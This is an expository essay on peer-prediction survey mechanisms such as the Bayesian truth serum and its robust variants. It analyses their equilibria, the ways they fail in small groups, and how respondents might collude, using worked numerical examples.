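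In practice, an organiser usually knows something about the subject, even if she doesn't know the prior. A pollster who found that 85 percent of people rank Picasso first would suspect that something had gone wrong. This knowledge helps only when the swapped result is implausible, and the swapped result from the firm's employees would be believable.

A language model's responses cannot be coordinated in advance, so what matters is which equilibrium training leads to. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward gives the same score to a model that tells the truth and one that always inverts it. They argue that an ordinary model begins close to honesty, and that any gradual move towards inversion would pass through mixtures of honest and inverted answers, which have lower information scores. They also suggest that scoring several questions together would remove the inverted equilibrium.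 Kong and Schoenebeck's result gives reason to doubt this, because respondents can apply the same relabelling to every question. Kong and Schoenebeck's own mechanism for many questions still allows honesty and relabelling to tie.

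## Why has nobody listed all the equilibria?

In the truth serum, each respondent's strategy affects everyone else's forecasts and scores, so finding the equilibria means solving for all the strategies at once. One can do this by hand for a small example with known numbers. Nobody has published a solution for the general case, and the equilibria change with the common prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

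### What an equilibrium requires

Let *a*(*j* | *i*) be the proportion of people with signal *i* who answer *j*. In a very large group, these proportions determine everything else:

Share of answer *j* in state *s*: *x*ⱼ(*s*) = Σᵢ *a*(*j* | *i*) p(*i* | *s*)

Best prediction for someone with signal *i*: *y*ⱼ(*i*) = Σₛ p(*s* | *i*) *x*ⱼ(*s*)

Expected information score of answer *j* for someone with signal *i*: Σₛ p(*s* | *i*) [ln *x*ⱼ(*s*) − Σₖ p(*k* | *s*) ln *y*ⱼ(*k*)]

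In equilibrium, everyone makes the best prediction, and nobody gives an answer if another has a higher expected score. Finding equilibria is difficult because the calculation is circular. The proportions determine the shares and predictions, which determine the scores, and the scores determine which answers people want to give. Those answers must then match the proportions we started with. Mathematicians call this a fixed-point problem.

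A variation on the hotel example shows what solving it involves. As before, 40 percent of stays at a well-run hotel are great, 40 percent fine and 20 percent bad. At a badly run one, the figures are now 10, 40 and 50 percent, so a guest can no longer learn anything about the hotel from a fine stay. Guests whose stay was great say "great", as do some proportion of those whose stay was fine. All other guests toss a coin to choose between "fine" and "bad", so all three words are still used.

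If none of the guests with fine stays say "great", the three groups predict that 34, 25 and 19 percent of guests will say it. If 63 percent of guests with fine stays say it, the predictions rise to 59, 50 and 44 percent, even though only one group has changed its answers. At about 63 percent, guests with fine stays expect the same score from every word, and this is an equilibrium. They would all prefer "great" if the proportion were higher, and the other two words if it were lower. The proportion appears inside ten different logarithms, so we have to find it numerically.

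### A list for one hotel

We can find every equilibrium for a very large group in the original hotel example, where a badly run hotel gives 10 percent great stays, 20 percent fine and 70 percent bad. Because the hotel is either well run or badly run, a single ratio describes what an answer reveals. The ratio is how often guests give that answer at a well-run hotel divided by how often they give it at a badly run one. If everyone is honest, the ratios are 4 for "great", 2 for "fine" and 2/7 for "bad".

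A guest wants an answer whose ratio is close to that of her own signal. Guests with great stays therefore choose the word with the highest ratio, and those with bad stays choose the lowest. Only guests with fine stays may have a difficult choice. There are three cases:

- The three words have different ratios. Only guests with fine stays use the middle word, so its ratio is exactly 2 and no other word suits them as well. This is honesty or a relabelling of it.
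- The words have two different ratios between them. Guests with fine stays then always do better by joining those with great stays, however they divide at first, which gives the merger from the previous section.
- All the words in use have the same ratio, which must be 1. The answers reveal nothing about the hotel and every score is zero.

The list is complete if an answer that nobody gives scores zero. In the altered hotel, guests with fine stays don't always prefer to join the same group, which is why the 63 percent equilibrium exists there and not here. With three or more states, a single ratio can't describe an answer, so there may be no highest or lowest word and this argument fails.

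Complete lists exist for some simpler games. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) finds all the equilibria of a different mechanism, for a sequence of questions with two possible signals. Knowing that there are only two signals helps in the truth serum too, as the previous section showed.

### Answers that nobody gives

If everyone says "high", the large-population formula again gives zero divided by zero for "low". Prelec's formula for finite groups avoids this. To compare one respondent's answer with another's prediction, the organiser counts the answers of everyone except those two, then adds one imaginary vote for each possible answer.

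With 100 people and two possible answers, this leaves 98 real votes for "high" and two imaginary votes, one for each answer. The adjusted shares are 99 percent "high" and 1 percent "low", which are also everyone's best predictions. For a group of *n*, they are 1 − 1/*n* and 1/*n*. A respondent's own answer isn't counted, so she scores ln(0.99/0.99) = 0 for "high" and ln(0.01/0.01) = 0 if she switches to "low". Unanimity is therefore an equilibrium, but not a strict one, since nobody loses by changing their answer.

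A merger also leaves an answer unused, and the same formula gives that answer a score of zero. With that score, the original hotel's merger is a strict equilibrium, as the previous section showed. In the altered hotel, guests with fine stays expect a score of about −0.02 whether they merge with the group above or the one below. They would do better to give the unused answer and score zero, so neither merger is an equilibrium.

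### Is honesty the only strict equilibrium?

Cvitanić and colleagues' claim that only honesty and its relabellings are strict equilibria appears in a footnote, for a model with finitely many states and signals. In their introduction, they describe the result more narrowly, saying that "budget-balanced" strict equilibria, in which the scores sum to zero, are necessarily *separating*, meaning people with different signals send different reports. Prelec also made the stronger claim in 2019, for a countably infinite sample, in slides without a proof.

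Much of the claim follows from a short argument. In an infinite population, everyone with the same signal faces the same choice. In a strict equilibrium their best answer is unique, so they all give it. If there are as many answers as signals, either every answer is used and people are honest up to relabelling, or at least one answer is unused. Whether the claim is true therefore depends entirely on how the organiser scores unused answers.

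The hotel survey has 27 ways to assign one of three words to each of three signals. The table shows which of these are equilibria in a very large group if unused answers score zero, as they do under Prelec's finite formula.

| Which guests share a word | Number of ways | Original hotel | Altered hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honesty and relabellings) | 6 | Strict | Strict |
| Great and fine | 6 | Strict | Not an equilibrium |
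| Fine and bad | 6 | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Great and bad | 6 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium, not strict |
| All three | 3 | Equilibrium, not strict | Equilibrium, not strict |

Unanimity isn't a strict equilibrium, so it doesn't contradict the claim, but the merger in the original hotel does. That hotel has twelve strict equilibria, and only six are honesty or relabellings of it.

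The narrower result about separating equilibria can still be true despite this example. In the merger, guests with great and fine stays give the same answer but predict different shares for "bad", 30 and 37 percent. If a report includes the prediction, people with different signals send different reports.

The stronger claim is true for these three-word surveys if it refers to strategies that are strict equilibria under *every* prior. The altered hotel example rules out all the mergers, leaving only the six relabellings. This reading suits an organiser who doesn't know the prior, but it is less reassuring about any particular group of respondents, who know their own prior and could use a merger that is a strict equilibrium under it.

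The claim could also hold under a different scoring convention. If the organiser scored a lone "great" as though it came from an honest guest in an honest population, a guest with a great stay would expect +0.144 from it and +0.133 from the merged answer, so merging would no longer be an equilibrium. But a convention that penalised every unused answer would make unanimity a strict equilibrium, and the claim would be false even for two answers.

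### Different strategies and small groups

The table covers only cases in which everyone with the same signal gives the same answer. People could also randomise or use different strategies from one another, which adds infinitely many possibilities. In a very large group, many of these are equivalent because only the average strategy matters.

In a small group, who uses which strategy also matters. Suppose Ann answers the Picasso question honestly, while Bob and Carl always say "yes". Whether or not Ann likes Picasso, she predicts that 100 percent of the others will say "yes". If Bob likes Picasso, he gives Ann a 15 percent chance of saying "yes" and knows that Carl will, so he predicts 57.5 percent. Two people with the same signal can therefore make different predictions. Kong and Schoenebeck derive each person's best prediction from the average strategy of everyone else, which differs from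 the whole group's average by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

People in small groups can also agree in advance on who will give which answer. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example for a mechanism of their own, in which three people answering a three-option question each choose a different option, regardless of their signals. The group then earns more than it would by being honest.

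In a finite population, the state also no longer fixes the share of guests who give each answer. If 20 honest guests stay at a well-run hotel, we expect eight to say "great", but the actual number will typically be about two higher or lower. Twenty guests choosing among three words can produce 231 different tallies, and the expected score is an average of logarithms over all of them. This differs from the logarithm of the average share, so the equations for a very large population are only approximate here.

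Cvitanić and colleagues expect their results to hold approximately for large finite samples, but they describe the exact theory as "very different" and leave it for future research. Schoenebeck and Yu also leave open when the truth serum remains strongly truthful in finite groups, or in groups whose members' signals follow different patterns.

### Bounds instead of lists

The proofs that honesty pays best work without a list of equilibria, by bounding the information that garbled answers can contain, as the previous section showed. Kong and Schoenebeck use a similar approach for their own mechanism. They take an arbitrary equilibrium, replace everyone's predictions with the best ones, and then replace individual strategies with their average. They bound how much each replacement can change the payments, then compare the result with honesty.

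The organiser can't work out from such a bound how many equilibria there are or how misleading their answers would be. In the original hotel, the merger's average information score is only about 5 percent lower than honesty's, but every guest who had a great stay, on average a quarter of all guests, gives a false answer. High scores alone therefore don't show that the answers are honest.

Researchers describe three things in this literature as hard to characterise, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the full set of equilibria of the truth serum. The second is the number of respondents needed for honesty to be an equilibrium, which Witkowski and Parkes point out depends on the unknown prior. The third, which Schoenebeck and Yu describe this way, is the set of equilibria of the Disagreement Mechanism, Kong and Schoenebeck's design for small groups. Solving one of these problems wouldn't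 necessarily solve the others. Even if an organiser knew that a survey had enough respondents to make honesty an equilibrium, the merger might also be one.

### Which equilibrium would people reach?

To predict what respondents will do, an organiser needs some account of how they choose or learn their strategies, even if she has a complete list of equilibria.

If a very large group answers the same survey repeatedly, and everyone chooses the best answer given the previous round, the average information score never falls from one round to the next. This assumes that predictions adjust correctly each time and that unused answers score zero. People who change their answers choose ones that better match what their signals imply about the state. The meaning of each answer then adjusts to the people who now give it, which improves the match again. The process moves towards more informative answers,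 but it can stop before everyone answers honestly.

In the original hotel, the group gets stuck in the merger if guests begin carelessly. Suppose each guest is honest half the time and otherwise picks a word at random. The random answers make every word less informative, so "great" now suggests roughly what an honest "fine" would. Guests with fine stays expect +0.040 from "great" and +0.030 from "fine", so in the next round they all say "great", and nobody says "fine" after that. If guests are honest 80 percent of the time at the start, those with fine stays prefer "fine", and the group reaches honesty in one round. In the altered hotel, any amount of honesty at the start is enough for the group to become honest.

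A few people who are always honest can eliminate some equilibria. If 1 percent of guests in the merger answer honestly whatever the others do, only they use the spare word, so it keeps its honest meaning. Other guests whose stay matches the word then do better by using it too, so the merger is no longer an equilibrium. Unanimity stops being one for the same reason. Nearby equilibria can survive if some guests lie in exactly the proportions needed to cancel out the honest ones, but it is hard to see how a group would arrange that. A relabelling is more robust, because 1 percent of honest answers barely changes what each word means when everyone else has swapped. In a survey of 100 people, though, 1 percent is a single guest, and chance variation could easily hide her effect.

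These results give some support to the argument by Mytsyk and colleagues that training should keep a language model near honesty. Their questions have only two answers, so a partial merger like the hotel's cannot occur. But training changes a model in small steps, using scores from finite groups of responses, so the argument about best replies in a very large population doesn't directly apply.

The definition of equilibrium also covers only one person changing strategy at a time. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of people can gain by changing strategies together. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) cites a 2019 result by Gao and colleagues that honesty cannot be a strong equilibrium in many peer-prediction mechanisms.

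A secret agreement among some respondents isn't an equilibrium of the truth serum, and so wouldn't appear in a list of equilibria, because it works only while everyone else expects honesty. Suppose 10 percent of people rank Picasso first and say "yes", and another 10 percent, who don't, secretly agree to say "yes" too. The share of "yes" doubles to 20 percent. The other respondents don't know about the agreement, so the geometric mean of the predictions stays near 10.7 percent, and everyone who says "yes" gets an information score of about +0.63. The conspirators would have scored about zero by being honest. They also predict the shares more accurately than anyone else, so they gain on both parts of the score. If everyone learned of the plan, predictions for "yes" would rise and most of the gain would disappear.

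## Why does it fail in small groups, and how was that repaired?

Prelec's theorem holds for a very large population. The 2004 paper also gives a formula for finite groups, but with that formula honesty is an equilibrium only when the group is large enough. Later designs work with two or three respondents. Most add a condition on what people believe, and all lose some of the truth serum's protection against collusion.

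### Prelec's formula for finite groups

The finite formula compares a respondent with every other respondent in turn. When the organiser compares Ann with Bob, she leaves out both their reports and uses those of the remaining *n* − 2 people to compute:

- *x̄*ₖ = (number of remaining people who answer *k* + 1) / (*n* − 2 + *m*), where *m* is the number of possible answers
- *ȳ*ₖ = the geometric mean of the remaining people's predictions for *k*

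If Ann answers *j* and predicts *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, this comparison earns her

ln(*x̄*ⱼ / *ȳ*ⱼ) + α Σₖ *x̄*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x̄*ₖ)

Her score is the sum over all *n* − 1 comparisons. The added 1 is the imaginary vote for each answer, which moves the shares towards an even split, slightly in a large group and heavily in a small one.

### Three people and a camera

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which the formula rewards lying. We can illustrate it with a camera. With probability 0.7 the camera is good and pleases 80 percent of its buyers. Otherwise it is poor and pleases 10 percent. A pleased buyer expects the next buyer to be pleased with probability 0.764, and a disappointed buyer expects this with probability 0.339.

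Ann, Bob and Carl each buy the camera, and Ann is pleased. When the organiser compares her with Bob, only Carl's reports remain. If Carl is honest, there are two possibilities:

| Carl's signal | Adjusted share of "pleased" | Carl's prediction for "pleased" | Ann's information score for "pleased" | Ann's information score for "disappointed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 67% | 76% | −0.14 | +0.35 |
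| Disappointed | 33% | 34% | −0.02 | +0.01 |

In both cases, Ann scores higher by saying "disappointed". The comparison with Carl works the same way. At α = 1, her expected score, including the prediction scores, is about −0.45 if she is honest and +0.30 if she gives the false answer with an honest prediction.

The imaginary votes cause the failure. With one real vote and two imaginary ones, the share for "pleased" can never exceed two thirds, but a pleased Carl predicts 76 percent. The popular answer therefore looks less common than predicted, and the unpopular one looks more common. The organiser can't drop the imaginary votes, because the share of one answer would always be zero, and every answer would risk a score of minus infinity.

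In a very large group, the shares are 80 or 10 percent and the false answer no longer pays. These are Ann's information scores if everyone else is honest:

| Camera | Probability Ann gives it | "Pleased" | "Disappointed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | +0.21 | −0.37 |
| Poor | 5% | −1.30 | +0.41 |
| Expected | | +0.13 | −0.33 |

Witkowski and Parkes give the expected scores as +0.191 and −0.243. They put Ann's average estimate, 76.4 percent, into the logarithms instead of working out each state separately. Honesty has the higher expected score under both methods.

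The imaginary votes distort the predictions too. With three respondents, Ann's best prediction is the adjusted share she expects, 59 percent, rather than 76 percent. With 100 respondents, it is 75.9 percent. An organiser could correct for this by adding the imaginary votes to everyone's predictions before scoring them. In the camera example, Ann would then expect +0.03 per comparison from an honest answer and −0.12 from a false one. But if pleased buyers predicted 25 percent and disappointed buyers 24.9 percent, pleased buyers in a group of three would still do better to lie.

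### How large is large enough?

The required number of respondents depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. If the others are honest, Ann does better by answering honestly once the group has six members. The Picasso survey needs about 30 respondents, because the imaginary votes make the rare answer "yes" look more popular than it is. In a group of 20, someone who doesn't rank Picasso first would do better by answering "yes".

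The number of respondents needed rises further when people know the population well. Suppose 40 percent of people would say "yes" to a question, and everyone knows that share as well as if they had made 10,000 observations. An honest answer then has only a tiny advantage over a false one, and about 2,000 respondents are needed to make the distortion smaller than that advantage.

In the camera example, honest respondents also expect to lose money, so they would rather not take part. The organiser can add a fixed fee to every payment, but no fee is large enough to prevent a loss in every case. Under the finite formula, a prediction of 0 or 100 percent always scores minus infinity, because every answer has at least its imaginary vote.

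### Counting one's own answer

The simpler formula, designed for very large populations, has a different problem when an organiser applies it to a small group. It counts everyone's reports, so a respondent's own answer is part of the share she is predicting. In a group of *n*, her prediction score alone is highest if she predicts

(1/*n*) × her own answer + (1 − 1/*n*) × her belief about the others

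In a group of ten, Ann should therefore predict that 78.8 percent will say "pleased", although she believes that 76.4 percent of the others will.

Her prediction also enters the group's geometric mean. By predicting less support for her own answer, she makes it look more surprisingly common and raises her information score. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that at α = 1 these two effects cancel exactly in a group of any size, so her best prediction is her true belief about the others. No other weight has this property. Ann should predict 73.5 percent when α is one half, and 77.7 percent when it is 2. If α is 1/*n* or less, she has no best prediction, because she can raise her expected score without limit by predicting ever less support for her own answer.

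This result conflicts with the advice to set α below 1 so that a group gains by being honest. In a small group, an organiser can't have both exactly honest predictions and a collective reward for honesty. The result covers only predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers score higher than answers that follow a user's stated view only when the group is large enough, and they can't say how large.

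### The robust truth serum

Witkowski and Parkes's own design, first published in 2012, makes honesty a strict equilibrium for any group of three or more, as long as the question has only two answers. It asks for the same answer and prediction as Prelec's. To score Ann, the organiser needs two other people:

1. She takes Bob's prediction *y* for "pleased".
2. If Ann says "pleased", she moves the prediction up by δ. If Ann says "disappointed", she moves it down by δ. Here δ is the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*, so the result stays between 0 and 1.
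3. She scores the result as a forecast of Carl's answer, using the quadratic rule. A forecast *q* earns 2*q* − *q*² if Carl says "pleased" and 1 − *q*² if he says "disappointed".
4. She scores Ann's own prediction against Carl's answer by the same rule, and adds the two scores.

Witkowski and Parkes call the moved prediction a *shadow* forecast. Ann never states it, but her answer determines which of two forecasts the organiser scores.

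Under this rule, someone who believes *p* but submits *q* loses (*p* − *q*)² on average, so she does better with whichever of two forecasts is closer to her belief. The two shadow forecasts are equally far from Bob's prediction, so Ann wants the upper one if her belief is above Bob's prediction and the lower one if it is below.

Ann doesn't see Bob's prediction, but she can consider each signal he might have received. The table shows what she would believe about Carl if she knew both her own signal and Bob's.

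| Bob's signal | Bob's prediction | Ann's belief if she is pleased | Ann's belief if she is disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 76.4% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| Disappointed | 33.9% | 66.4% | 17.2% |

In both rows, Bob's prediction lies between Ann's two possible beliefs. This is always so, because Bob has seen one signal and Ann would be adding a second. A good experience always raises the estimate and a bad one lowers it. If Ann is pleased, she wants the upper forecast whatever Bob experienced, so she says "pleased". If she is disappointed, she wants the lower one, so she says "disappointed". The proof assumes a common prior and that every signal is possible in every state, but it doesn't depend on the size of the group.

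If Ann is pleased, she expects a score of 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a false one. The version in an earlier technical report by Witkowski and Parkes moves the prediction only half as far, which gives her 0.81 and 0.75. Both versions are truthful, but lying lowers her expected score more when the move is larger.

The proof relies on the quadratic rule because the logarithmic rule doesn't always favour the forecast nearer to a person's belief. If Bob is pleased, the two shadow forecasts are 100 percent and 53 percent. Ann's belief of 79.5 percent is closer to 100 percent, but under the logarithmic rule that forecast would risk a score of minus infinity, so she would lie to get the 53 percent forecast.

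The total score is always between 0 and 2, so nobody has to pay, and a prediction of 0 or 100 percent can't make the score infinite. The organiser can score respondents in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers before the next group starts. With Prelec's formula, she has to keep all the answers secret until the survey closes.

The design does not help when everyone already knows the frequencies. A lie lowers the score by 4δ times the gap between Ann's belief and Bob's prediction, averaged over what Bob might have experienced. In the earlier survey about gender, where respondents have knowledge equivalent to 10,000 observations, the gap is 0.005 percentage points. At £100 per unit of score, lying would cost a respondent a penny.

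### More than two answers

With three answers, the organiser has to decide which predictions to lower when she raises one. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, avoid this by returning to payment for agreement, with a prize that depends on how surprising the agreement is. If Ann answers *k*, she earns

1 / (Bob's prediction for *k*) if Bob also answers *k*, and 0 otherwise

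The organiser adds a strictly proper score for Ann's own prediction, with Bob's answer as the outcome. Two respondents are enough.

If the Picasso lover says "yes", Bob agrees with probability 0.15, and in that case he will have predicted 15 percent for "yes". The prize is then 1/0.15, so her expected prize is 0.15 × 1/0.15 = 1. If she says "no", Bob agrees with probability 0.85 and will have predicted 90.6 percent for "no", so her expected prize is 0.85 × 1/0.906, or about 0.94.

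In general, someone with signal *i* who answers *k* expects p(*k* | *i*) / p(*k* | *k*). This is 1 if she is honest, and less than 1 for every lie if people with each signal *k* expect answer *k* to be more common than anyone else does. Radanovic and Faltings call this condition *self-predicting*. It doesn't require people to think they are in the majority. In their example with three answers, a respondent believes that 30 percent of people share her signal and 40 percent have one particular other signal, but she still expects 1 from honesty and 0.67 and 0.6 from the two lies.

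For two answers, the condition follows from the assumptions that Witkowski and Parkes make. For three or more, it can fail even when Prelec's conditions hold. In the original hotel example, honest guests make these predictions:

| Guest's stay | Predicts "great" | Predicts "fine" | Predicts "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Fine | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Bad | 17% | 24% | 59% |

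A guest who had a great stay expects more people to say "fine" than a guest who had a fine stay does, because a great stay is better evidence that the hotel is well run, and well-run hotels have more fine stays. The guest with the great stay therefore expects 0.36/0.333 = 1.08 from saying "fine" and 1 from telling the truth. In a very large group, the truth serum would reward her for honesty.

Radanovic and Faltings note that the condition holds under several standard statistical models, including the one used here for Picasso, in which each observation adds only to the count for its own answer. It is less likely to hold for ratings on a scale, where the shares of neighbouring grades tend to rise and fall together. Witkowski's 2014 doctoral thesis extended the shadow method to more than two answers, but that version needs a similar condition, that the estimated share of a person's own answer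 rises by more percentage points than that of any other answer. The hotel example violates this condition, because a fine stay raises the estimate for "great" by five points and the estimate for "fine" by three.

A large class of designs needs some such condition. Radanovic and Faltings call a payment *decomposable* if the score for the answer doesn't depend on the respondent's own prediction, and the score for the prediction doesn't depend on her own answer. They prove that with three or more answers, no decomposable payment is truthful for every way people might revise their beliefs. Their proof works by changing the predictions of people with one signal and leaving everyone else's alone, which can produce beliefs that interchangeable Bayesian respondents could not hold. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a decomposable payment could be truthful for the Bayesian respondents in Prelec's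 model.

### Comparing the predictions of people who agree

Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, gave up decomposability and so could drop the extra condition. Their new design uses the fact that people with the same signal and a common prior should make the same prediction. Ann's score is

−1 if she and Bob give the same answer but D(*y*ᴬ‖*y*ᴮ) > Θ, and 0 otherwise

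plus a strictly proper score for her prediction, with Bob's answer as the outcome. D measures how far Ann's prediction *y*ᴬ is from Bob's, for instance by relative entropy, and Θ is the difference the organiser tolerates. Under a common prior she can set Θ to zero, and two respondents are again enough.

If everyone else is honest, Ann's true prediction maximises her prediction score, and her true answer never incurs the penalty. Suppose a guest who had a great stay says "fine" but predicts honestly. She has a 36 percent chance of being paired with someone whose stay was fine and whose prediction therefore differs from hers, so she expects to lose 0.36.

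A more careful liar would also give the prediction that a guest with a fine stay would give. She would then avoid the penalty and lose only on her prediction score. Under the quadratic rule that loss is 0.007, on a payment that can range from 0 to 3, so honesty is still strictly better than this consistent lie, but only slightly.

A tolerance of zero is also impractical, because two honest respondents who write 15 percent and 14 percent would each lose a point. A positive Θ allows for rounding and some differences in people's priors, but it has to be larger than the usual difference between the percentages written by people with the same signal and smaller than the difference between those written by people with different signals.

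A second version avoids choosing Θ by using a third person. When Ann and Bob give the same answer and Carl gives a different one, Ann loses a point if her prediction is closer to Carl's than to Bob's. If Ann says "fine" after a great stay, she loses a point when Bob had a fine stay and Carl a great one, which happens 13 percent of the time.

Radanovic and Faltings also adapt the design to measurements on a continuous scale, such as air pollution, by treating two reports as matching if they fall within the same randomly sized interval. They found a limit on how far people's priors can differ in this setting. If signals follow a normal distribution, a person who expected clean air and measured a high value can make the same forecast as one who expected dirty air and measured a lower value. No payment based on an answer and a prediction can then make both honest.

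### Without predictions

Asking for predictions makes a survey longer, but an organiser who knows nothing about the prior needs them. Jurca and Faltings proved a result of this kind in 2011, and Radanovic and Faltings show that it holds even for self-predicting beliefs.

Suppose a question has two answers and there are two respondents. The organiser pays one amount when both say "yes" and another when both say "no". To keep the Picasso lover honest, the payment for matching on "yes" must be more than 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times the payment for matching on "no". To keep the others honest, it must be less than 9.6 times as large. But on a question that divides opinion evenly, where people whose honest answer is "yes" expect 52 percent to say "yes" and the rest expect 48 percent, the ratio must be between 0.92 and 1.08. No single ratio works for both questions, and without predictions the organiser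 can't tell which kind she is asking.

The exception is a question on which everyone believes their own answer is the most common one. Counting the customers in a restaurant might be an example. A fixed payment for agreement is enough for such a question.

The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues replaces the predictions with a published tally of earlier answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of output agreement. A respondent whose answer matches another person's earns a prize inversely proportional to that answer's share of the tally. If 10 percent of the tallied answers are "yes", the Picasso lover expects 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 from "yes" and 0.85/0.90 = 0.94 from "no".

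Its condition on beliefs is that a person's own answer raises their estimate for that answer by a larger proportion than their estimate for any other. For Bayesian respondents with a common prior, this is equivalent to the self-predicting condition of 2013, so it fails for the same hotel, although different guests are tempted to lie. Guests with fine stays would now say "great", because a fine stay raises their estimate for "great" by a fifth and their estimate for "fine" by only a ninth.

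The tally must also be close to what respondents believed beforehand. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) points out that a related idea, estimating a prior from past ratings, is circular. Either people rated honestly without an incentive, so the mechanism is unnecessary, or the ratings are unreliable. Faltings and colleagues allow for an inaccurate tally in the early rounds, but can then prove good behaviour only under further restrictions on the possible answers.

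### Without a common prior

Witkowski and Parkes's other design lets everyone have their own prior, which nobody else needs to know. A single prediction from each person is not enough for this, because people with opposite experiences can make the same prediction. If a buyer predicts that 34 percent of people will be pleased with the camera, she may be a disappointed buyer who initially thought there was a 70 percent chance that the model was good, or a pleased one who initially thought there was a 6 percent chance.

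The organiser therefore asks each buyer for one prediction before she receives the camera and another after she has used it. The organiser infers that the buyer was pleased if the second prediction is higher and disappointed if it is lower. The organiser then scores both predictions with a strictly proper rule, using another buyer's inferred answer as the outcome.

If Ann is disappointed, her estimate of the chance that the other buyer was pleased might fall from 59 to 34 percent. Under the quadratic rule, she earns a total of 1.40 for the two predictions if the other buyer was pleased and 1.54 if he was disappointed. (Witkowski and Parkes give 1.54 for a pleased buyer, but their calculation is for a disappointed one.) The organiser's inference about Ann affects only other people's payments, so she has no reason to distort either prediction, and her honest predictions reveal her signal.

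In a variant, Ann's second report is a plain answer instead of a prediction. The organiser moves her first prediction up or down by a fixed δ, depending on her answer, and scores the result. Ann would then want to adjust her first prediction in advance, so the organiser makes the best adjustment for her. To do this, the organiser must know a minimum amount by which a good or bad experience changes people's estimates. Asking for two predictions avoids that requirement.

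Both versions work with two respondents, but only if the question has two possible answers and the organiser can reach people before they have their signals. A hotel can do this when guests book, but the Picasso pollster can't.

### What collusion pays

The proofs for these designs show that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the highest-scoring one, and in the camera example it isn't. The table compares the average honest score with each person's score if everyone says "pleased" and predicts that everyone will. Every design except the truth serum, which uses logarithms, scores predictions by the same quadratic rule, from 0 to 1.

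| Design | Everyone honest | Everyone says "pleased" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum, very large group, α = ½ | 0.07 | 0 |
| Robust truth serum | 1.60 | 2 |
| Radanovic and Faltings, 2013 | 1.80 | 2 |
| Radanovic and Faltings, 2014 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Predictions before and after | 1.56 | Almost 2 |

Under the robust truth serum, the highest possible score is 2. When everyone says "pleased", Bob predicts 100 percent, δ is zero, and the shadow forecast is perfect whatever Ann answers, so she gains nothing by dissenting. In the two designs by Radanovic and Faltings, the scores for the answers are the same in both columns, so colluders gain only because their predictions are easier. The organiser could shrink that gain by giving predictions less weight, but not eliminate it.

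Another weakness of the 2013 design is that its prize has no upper limit. If a whole group says "pleased" while predicting 1 percent for it, each member earns 100 points for the answer. This isn't an equilibrium, since any member could gain up to one more point by correcting her own prediction, but that gain is too small to matter much to a group of friends. The Peer Truth Serum is open to a similar scheme, in which everyone gives whichever answer has the smallest share of the tally, although the prize shrinks as those answers are added to the tally.

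Radanovic and Faltings don't examine the dishonest equilibria in either of their papers. Witkowski and Parkes discuss them briefly for the robust truth serum and offer a partial remedy for groups of four or more. The organiser fixes a total budget, leaves out one person at random, scores the rest, and gives that person the unspent money. Respondents don't know who will be left out, so each still does best by being honest if the others are. As with the truth serum at α = 1, the group's total is then fixed, so the group earns the same whether it colludes or is honest. Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism is meant to give honesty a strict advantage in groups as small as six.

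## Can honesty be the best-paid equilibrium with only a few respondents?

Honesty can be the best-paid equilibrium with as few as three respondents. Schoenebeck and Yu describe two designs in which three people earn more in total by answering honestly than in any other equilibrium, except those in which they merely relabel the answers. No organiser can avoid this exception without knowing the prior. An earlier design, Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism, requires six people and has a weaker guarantee, but respondents answer only the two questions used in the truth serum.

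### Rewarding a group for disagreeing

People can profit from colluding in the earlier small-group designs because, if they all plan to give the same answer, they can predict each other's answers perfectly. The organiser can see that their predictions are then all alike. Kong and Schoenebeck keep each person's incentives the same but pay the whole group more when people who give different answers also make different predictions.

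They start from a version of Radanovic and Faltings's 2014 design, which penalises people who give the same answer but make different predictions. The organiser then proceeds as follows:

1. She divides the respondents into two groups and compares each person with a random member of the same group. When she compares Ann with Bob, Ann earns α times the score of her prediction, under any strictly proper rule, with Bob's answer as the outcome. If they gave the same answer, Ann also loses β times the amount that someone who believed Bob's prediction would expect to lose by stating Ann's.
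2. She adds up what the other group earned in step 1 and deducts an equal share of it from each member of Ann's group. She does the same for the other group, so the payments from the first two steps sum to zero.
3. For each respondent she picks two other people at random, from either group, and adds a reward that depends on their predictions *p* and *q*:

D\*(*p*, *q*) if the two gave different answers, −√D\*(*p*, *q*) if they gave the same answer

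Here D\* is the *Hellinger divergence*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D\*(*p*, *q*) = Σₖ (√*p*ₖ − √*q*ₖ)²

Ann can't affect the deduction in step 2 or the reward in step 3, because both depend only on other people's reports. The game therefore has the same equilibria as step 1 alone, and honesty is a strict equilibrium. But the group's total now comes entirely from step 3.

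In the camera example, the Hellinger divergence between the predictions of pleased and disappointed buyers is 0.193. Two random buyers have different experiences 27.8 percent of the time, so the average reward in an honest group is 0.054 per person. If everyone says "pleased" and predicts that everyone else will, the reward is zero. Partial lying also lowers the average, which would fall to 0.010 if each buyer had a one-in-ten chance of giving the wrong answer and everyone allowed for this in their predictions.

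Colluders could avoid this loss by pretending to disagree in their predictions. Step 1 discourages this, because anyone who knows what the others will say earns more by predicting it accurately. Kong and Schoenebeck describe each colluder as implicitly admitting to the collusion for her own gain, which lowers everyone's total.

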